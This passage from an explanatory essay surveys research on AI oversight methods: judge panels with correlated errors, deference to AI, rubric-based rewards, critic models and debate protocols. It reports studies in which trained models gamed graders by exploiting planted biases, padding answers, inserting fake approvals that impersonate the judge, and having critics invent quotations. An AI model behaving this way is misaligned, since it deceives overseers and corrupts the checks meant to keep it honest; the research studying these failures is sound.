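The judges in the right-hand column decide without talking to each other, but they share a weakness that makes each of them slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Putting the question to a vote therefore makes the wrong answer almost certain.

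The average shift in the detective debates was 8.6 points, which is smaller than a 15-point drop. If judges start at 60%, the average shift would leave each one right 51.4% of the time and a panel of eleven right about 54% of the time, so the vote would lose most of its value but still beat chance. A drop of 14.2 points, the upper end of the confidence interval, would leave each judge right less than half the time. The average shift would also push judges who start at 57.6%, as in the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, below half.

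Judges can also share errors without any trick, by finding the same questions misleading. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. Let ε be each judge's error rate and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the share of wrong votes among *K* judges is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

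The panel is therefore only as steady as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are as steady as about two independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that correlated errors undermine panels of LLM judges in practice. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

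Independent proof checkers are useful for the same reason as independent judges, and lean4lean failed in the Collatz case because its developers had copied the faulty part. But developers can read the code of two checkers to see what they have in common, which nobody can do with two people.

### Judge hacking and diverse juries

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's biases. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also predicts that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve the majority's mistake.

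Carro and colleagues found some support for that prediction among language models. They tested panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with most or nearly half of the voters assigned the same false belief. Increasing the panel from three voters to seven raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not test voting with a mixed panel.

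Diversity helps if the jurors have different weaknesses. If a trick lowers accuracy from 60% to 45% for only three of the eleven jurors, the majority is right about 66% of the time, compared with 37% when the trick works on everyone. Choosing such a jury requires knowing which people fall for which tricks, but in the detective experiment neither expertise nor familiarity with a trick predicted who would resist it. A debater could also combine several tricks in one speech to sway more of the jury.

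### When judges expect the AI to be right

Judges can share a bias before hearing any argument. People who evaluate a capable AI system usually know it is capable, so they may lean towards whatever it says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always.

Their first study used difficult questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The 192 participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

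In the second study, participants read the model's long answers and checked them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

If every judge deferred to a model like this, a panel of eleven would always be unanimous, which would look like strong evidence, but it would be wrong 25% of the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with deference to the model, which is harder to beat than guessing. The usual consultancy experiments don't make this comparison, because deferring to the consultant scores only 50%.

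Assigning sides in a debate can hide which answer the AI itself favours, so the judge is less able to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this answer can always be hidden, since judges may see it beforehand or guess it.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the benefit of working together may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

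## Grading by fixed rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, for grading an answer. It replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones, in the hope that rhetoric will sway graders less on narrow questions. A reader who can't tell whether a long medical answer is good may still be able to tell whether it gives the right age range. A warm tone may improve the reader's opinion of the whole answer, but it shouldn't change their judgment of whether the answer mentions an age.

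The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) holds that splitting quality into criteria makes it practical to check answers in fields without an automatic test. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, connect rubrics with the idea that judging is easier than producing. They had two small models write several stories on the same prompt and pick their own favourite. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to single drafts more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. A model can therefore recognise a better story than it usually writes, at least by a stronger model's standards.

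### From criteria to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics, previously a way of testing finished models, to provide reward during training. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer and sorted them into four categories of importance. An LLM judge then graded the answers of the model being trained.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric of 16 criteria for a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, an injury in which a ligament at a child's elbow slips out of place. The table adapts five of the criteria and assigns them categories for illustration, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used.

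| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says it peaks between ages 2 and 3 | Important | 0.7 |
| Says it becomes much rarer after age 5 | Important | 0.7 |
| Links the risk to loose ligaments | Optional | 0.3 |
| Leaves out unrelated details of treatment | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The score is

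$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An answer that says "mostly between one and four, and rarely after five" meets the first, third and last criteria in the table. It scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3.6, or about 0.72. If a rubric's only criterion is whether the answer matches a known solution, the formula reduces to marking the answer right or wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way and compared it with one trained on a single overall score from 1 to 10. The best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. The science result is the more independent evidence, because HealthBench also grades answers by rubric.

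Their best method showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of using the formula. This partly restores the broad verdict that rubrics were supposed to replace. The researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle. A rubric that applied the same criteria to every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

### Two ways to get an undeserved score

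Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An answer meets six of them, but the grader credits eight, so it scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. Another answer meets seven, and the grader credits only those seven, so it scores 0.7 and ranks below the first. Training on these scores makes the worse kind of answer more common.

A more accurate grader would put the rival ahead, at 0.7 to 0.6. But suppose the rival also recommends a dangerous dose, and none of the ten criteria mentions doses. Even a perfect grader would still put it ahead, because the rubric omits something that matters. The specification gap in formal proof is the same kind of problem.

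Grading errors can also become more common as training goes on. Suppose that early in training the grader credited six criteria, of which the answer met five. Later it credits eight, of which the answer meets six. Half of the increase in credits is then undeserved, although the undeserved share of all credits is only a quarter.

In 2026, three research groups measured how far a training grader's scores could drift from a better measure of quality: Yang and colleagues; Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*; and Wang, Hao and colleagues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

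| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (4 billion) | Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) |
| Tasks | Medicine, science | Health, following instructions | Medicine, science |
| Training grader | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B with an added bias | GPT-4o-mini |
| Reference grader | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-27B without the bias | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

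### Graders that give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps. They calculated what share of the training grader's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three reference graders rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The true rates may be higher, since a credit counted as deserved if even one reference grader approved it.

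Training a larger model did not prevent the problem. In medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

On HealthBench, which the researchers had not used for training, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by step 450.

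The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something only implied in the answer, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general discussion of the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions.

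These are the kind of mistakes a lenient grader makes. Narrow questions did not prevent them, because a lenient grader can still accept an answer that only comes close to meeting a narrow criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a better grader. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model would have been to write them without the rubric. In every main run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference graders' scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's scores couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because they kept rising almost to the end of training.

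### True quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues describe a grader's score *J* as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the grader's biases, and ε is random noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of *B* while average true quality stays flat or falls. In ordinary training, researchers observe only the total.

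To separate the terms, the researchers deliberately added a bias to the scores. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer by the rubric. Another checked for a particular feature, and any answer that had it received a bonus of 0.5. The features included favoured words, a rigid three-part format, polite closing remarks and praise for the answer itself. The researchers treated the score without the bonus as true quality. On a sample of answers, it differed from their own grades by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

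The model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings. To explain the differences in timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, which compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
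|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | A stock closing phrase ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Favoured words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. There were only six runs, so this pattern may not hold generally. If it does, models will first exploit a grader's bias toward features that often accompany quality, which are the hardest to recognise as tricks.

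The researchers counted hacking as starting when the gap between the two scores reached about 0.1 and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. The size of the bonus limited the gap to 0.5. A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. For the stock phrase in health answers, a bonus of 0.3 moved the start from step 91 to step 133.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. Training without the planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bias and 23.7 after training with it.

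Here rhetoric did raise scores despite the rubric, but only because the researchers had built a grader that rewarded it. The experiment shows how readily a model learns to exploit a grader's bias through training, but not how strongly ordinary graders favour answers that contain self-praise.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even with the more accurate grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training could make answers worse. They had three reference models compare medical answers from before and after training. The models preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

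| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. A rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might be false, bloated or irrelevant.

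The researchers say their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since they didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics. But HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of their rubric weight to avoiding faults, and there the same model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions asked the judging models to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible advice for judging medical answers, but training had produced almost exactly that kind of list. No human readers judged overall quality, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

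### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence on questions outside the training set. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-Hard. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

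The reference grader's scores fell while the other grader's rose. A stricter reference grader would explain a gap between the scores, but not their movement in opposite directions. The late answers also looked like reward hacking. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length.

To address this, the researchers left a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. The model gets only scores, not the rubric, so it can't identify which criteria count. Within a step, all 16 of its attempts at a question are graded on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

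| 8-billion-parameter model, average over steps 400 to 600 | Reference score | Gap between graders |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine, about half hidden | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, all criteria | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about half hidden | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Hiding criteria did more to slow the decline in the reference score than to raise its peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria counted.

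Hiding criteria at random doesn't change their relative weights on average, so it is not obvious why it works. Suppose one answer leads by meeting a single criterion worth four points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average two points. But the first lead disappears half the time, while the second disappears only one time in 16. A model may therefore learn narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

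Hiding criteria works less well when the rubric repeats itself. For nursemaid's elbow, three criteria cover the same point in different words, that the injury becomes rare in older children. If each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight, and otherwise the same statement still earns reward. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and hid each group as a unit. In their main comparison, this raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

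Those smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. With half the criteria hidden, its reference score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% when all the criteria counted. Hiding similar criteria together did better in one pair of runs and worse in the other. The results across all settings are more convincing. Hiding criteria raised the reference score in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, and the gains were generally larger in science.

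Motwani and colleagues also changed the target while training a model to write short stories. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compared the trained model's answers in pairs. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off at 55% to 65%. With the gradual rubric, the win rate reached about 75%. Human evaluators preferred the new model's writing to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This human result doesn't depend on a model's judgment, although style can still influence which story a person prefers.

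### Checklists for human judges

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked US federal magistrate judges how much to award an injured plaintiff in an invented case. Some judges first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded about $880,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded about $1.25 million. *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same researchers, recommends checklists and tests that list the factors a judge must consider, but their experiments did not measure whether such aids work.

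David Quinn (2020) gives more direct evidence in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*. He asked 1,549 teachers to grade a child's writing sample that contained a hint about the author's race. On a vague scale for whether the writing was at grade level, teachers gave lower ratings when the hint suggested a Black author. When they used a rubric with clearly defined criteria, Quinn found no evidence of this bias. The author's race has no bearing on the quality of the writing, so the narrow criteria seem to have made teachers less persuadable.

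People can also apply narrow criteria to AI output consistently. Five members of Wang's team independently rated whether a planted trick was absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers. All five agreed on 85, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. But they had practised on examples, knew which trick to look for, and rated its presence rather than the quality of the answer.

None of these studies tested whether a checklist helps people resist deliberate persuasion. A persuader can adapt an argument to each item on the list, unlike a hint about race, which stays the same whatever rubric the teacher uses. Liu and colleagues suggested checklists for judges of their detective-story debates, and it would be straightforward to test them there. Half the judges could answer a few questions about the evidence before giving their verdict, and the researchers could compare how far the rhetorical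 tricks swayed each group.

### Rubrics and formal statements

A rubric, like a formal theorem, is set before anyone sees the answer, so a persuader can't gradually change what the judge is looking for. But a proof checker compares symbols, while a grader has to interpret the rubric's words. For example, if a criterion is that the response advises the reader to seek medical care, "You may want to mention this to your doctor" might or might not count.

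Mahmoud and colleagues needed extra rules for such cases. If a criterion requires ways to save electricity "such as" three examples, they instruct the grader to accept an answer that gives only one. But if a criterion lists several requirements without such a phrase, the answer must meet them all. Even with these rules, the reference models only partly matched medical and scientific experts who had graded the same criteria, scoring 79 to 81 on a measure where 100 means perfect agreement. That is within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders, so much of the disagreement may come from the criteria.

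Rubric authors can make a criterion mechanical so that it needs no interpretation, but it then measures less of what they care about. The full rubric for nursemaid's elbow requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A program could check for the phrase, and eloquence would not change the result, but an answer could include the phrase without explaining anything. Another criterion requires an explanation of why the injury becomes unlikely in older children. That is closer to what a worried parent needs, but checking it takes a reader who can tell a real explanation from one that only sounds right.

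## Critics trained to attack the answer

A critic is a model whose task is to find and argue the flaws in another model's answer. A rubric's author has to guess in advance what might be wrong with an answer, but a critic can respond to mistakes that nobody predicted. Suppose a critic reports that line 14 of a 200-line program divides by zero whenever the input is empty. A judge who can't tell whether the whole program works may still be able to check that one line, and what the line does doesn't depend on how confidently the program is described.

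A good critic could therefore give a persuadable judge some of the robustness of a proof checker. But the critic also has to address the judge in words, and it can describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Early critique models

Researchers at OpenAI tested the idea with human evaluators, using model-written critiques of summaries (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and of computer code (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics also reported problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but that their own answers were harder to criticise, so a critic can improve and still fall behind the answers it has to attack.

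Missed flaws and invented flaws harm training in different ways. If the critic misses a flaw, the judge may reward a bad answer, as they might have without a critic. If the critic invents a flaw, a good answer loses reward when the judge believes the objection, but a judge who checks it loses only time.

### Training the critic along with the generator

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and a generator together in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a model's verdicts instead of human ratings.

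The generator solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a critique of the solution. An LLM judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts each time. The generator's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts that accepted the answer, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

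A single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles under different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the experiment.

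The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of these rewards. They used it to measure how well the judge was doing, with a statistic called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and that the generator gradually learns to persuade the judge.

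| Stage (invented figures) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |

The fall in the share of correct verdicts, from 85% to 74%, understates how much the judge has worsened, because a judge who accepted everything would get 70%. The MCC shows how close the late judge has come to accepting everything. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

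### Results with and without a critic

When the generator trained without a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
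| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45.$$

The absolute gain is only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues care more about how long the accuracy lasted. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so if it declines afterward, the final model will probably be less accurate than it was at its peak.

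The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the judge-only version three times, the version with a critic four times and the version with the answer key once. When training with a critic, they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train the generator. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

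A second experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC was then least stable without a critic, more stable with one, and most stable when the generator could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge with a critic.

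Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, as human raters often do in RLHF, but the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than before. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

### Tricks that worked on every problem

The generator that trained without a critic developed crude tricks, such as inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, as if someone had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Lean would have discarded the remarks as comments, but the LLM judge read them along with the mathematics.

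The generator that trained with a critic did not use these tricks in its solutions, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why the critic had this effect.

The researchers offer a reason why reward hacking spreads so easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a generator trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller when the rewards came from the judge. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas different problems need different mathematical skills. If so, a model may need only a few exploitable problems to learn a trick that works on all of them.

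### The critic exploits the judge too

In preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length, which human judges of detective stories may share. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. In the main experiment, they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

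The limit kept the critic from dominating but didn't make it honest. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it received no reward when the judge accepted the answer. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, it also made up quotations from the solution.

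In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers will deploy only the generator's first answer, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic if it makes that answer better. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton found the actual critiques less impressive than the comparison suggests. The critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws.

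Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which critics also learned spurious objections. In that experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Its answers still became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the generator could no longer reply.

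Training against an unfair critic can still improve answers, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that spurious objections reduce these figures to 50% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, but the generator still does better by being right. If the critic gets every answer rejected, the gap is zero and training no longer rewards the generator for solving the problem. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs without a length limit, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report.

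A word limit also has a drawback, because a real but subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the answer key. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test had shown that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Apparently, identifying where a solution fails is easier than convincing a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

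### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested critics without training them. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the solver defended its answer with no critic involved.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

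| Critic and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

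In the first three pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone. In the last two, the critic and judge were about equal, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when they simplified the judge's instructions.

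Later results cast some doubt on how much checking even the better judges did. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, though the critic presumably erred on harder problems, where the judge would have struggled anyway. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule out such unchecked acceptance, because they cover only correct verdicts.

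The post also adds mathematics problems. On these, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.750 as a judge when it read only the solution, 0.746 after a debate, and 0.682 after consultancy. Debate did not improve on reading the solution alone, and it beat consultancy only because it avoided the harm that one-sided advocacy did.

Where critics did help, nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further exchanges made no measurable difference. This suits a developer who wants one verdict on one answer. But these results don't show what happens when a critic trains against the judge, which is when the tricks described by Kenton and colleagues appeared.

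### When nobody can find the flaw

A critic can sometimes detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the mistake, and the critiques discussed so far depend on locating it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges.

They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, using tests that don't reveal the factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but to say which, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is impractical at this size.

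Bob was in a better position when he and Alice argued about the number of primes up to 100. There he could count each half himself, so he always knew which one to challenge. Here he can only guess, and each guess has about a 50% chance of following the flaw. After 30 splits, the chance that he is still on its track is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{30}\approx \text{one in a billion}.$$

The judge almost always ends up examining a true claim, so Alice wins. She doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

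Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, in which people could build similar arguments for every question the researchers had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is about one in 1,000, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

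A judge who rejected all long arguments would also reject some honest ones. In one honest physics argument, about 30 subclaims covered less than half of the reasoning. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right. When a critic says "there is probably a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", the judge can't easily tell whether the argument is obfuscated or the critic is trying to discredit a good one.

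### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic, Bob, estimates how likely Alice's answer is to be right instead of having to find the flaw. Alice's first reward depends on that estimate. She then breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. To earn more, Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The procedure repeats with the chosen subclaim until it reaches something simple enough for a human to judge.

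Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of the large number into ten ranges and claims that each is free of factors. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but neither side can guess which. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while giving almost no chance that all ten are true. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. To simplify, suppose a judge could settle that claim at once, and that Alice gains or loses the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and Bob's figure. Her expected gain is

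$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.09-0.09=0.$$

Alice can profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can use not much more computation than she does to find probabilities she can hardly improve on. The computation Bob needs grows as 2 to the power of three times the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have only a few.

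The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But in an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

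An honest Alice can lose if every argument available to her is unstable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which protects the judge but also rules out some correct answers. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

Trained models may not behave as a proof about ideal players predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the protocol with language-model agents and trained them on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

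### Disputes about how much something matters

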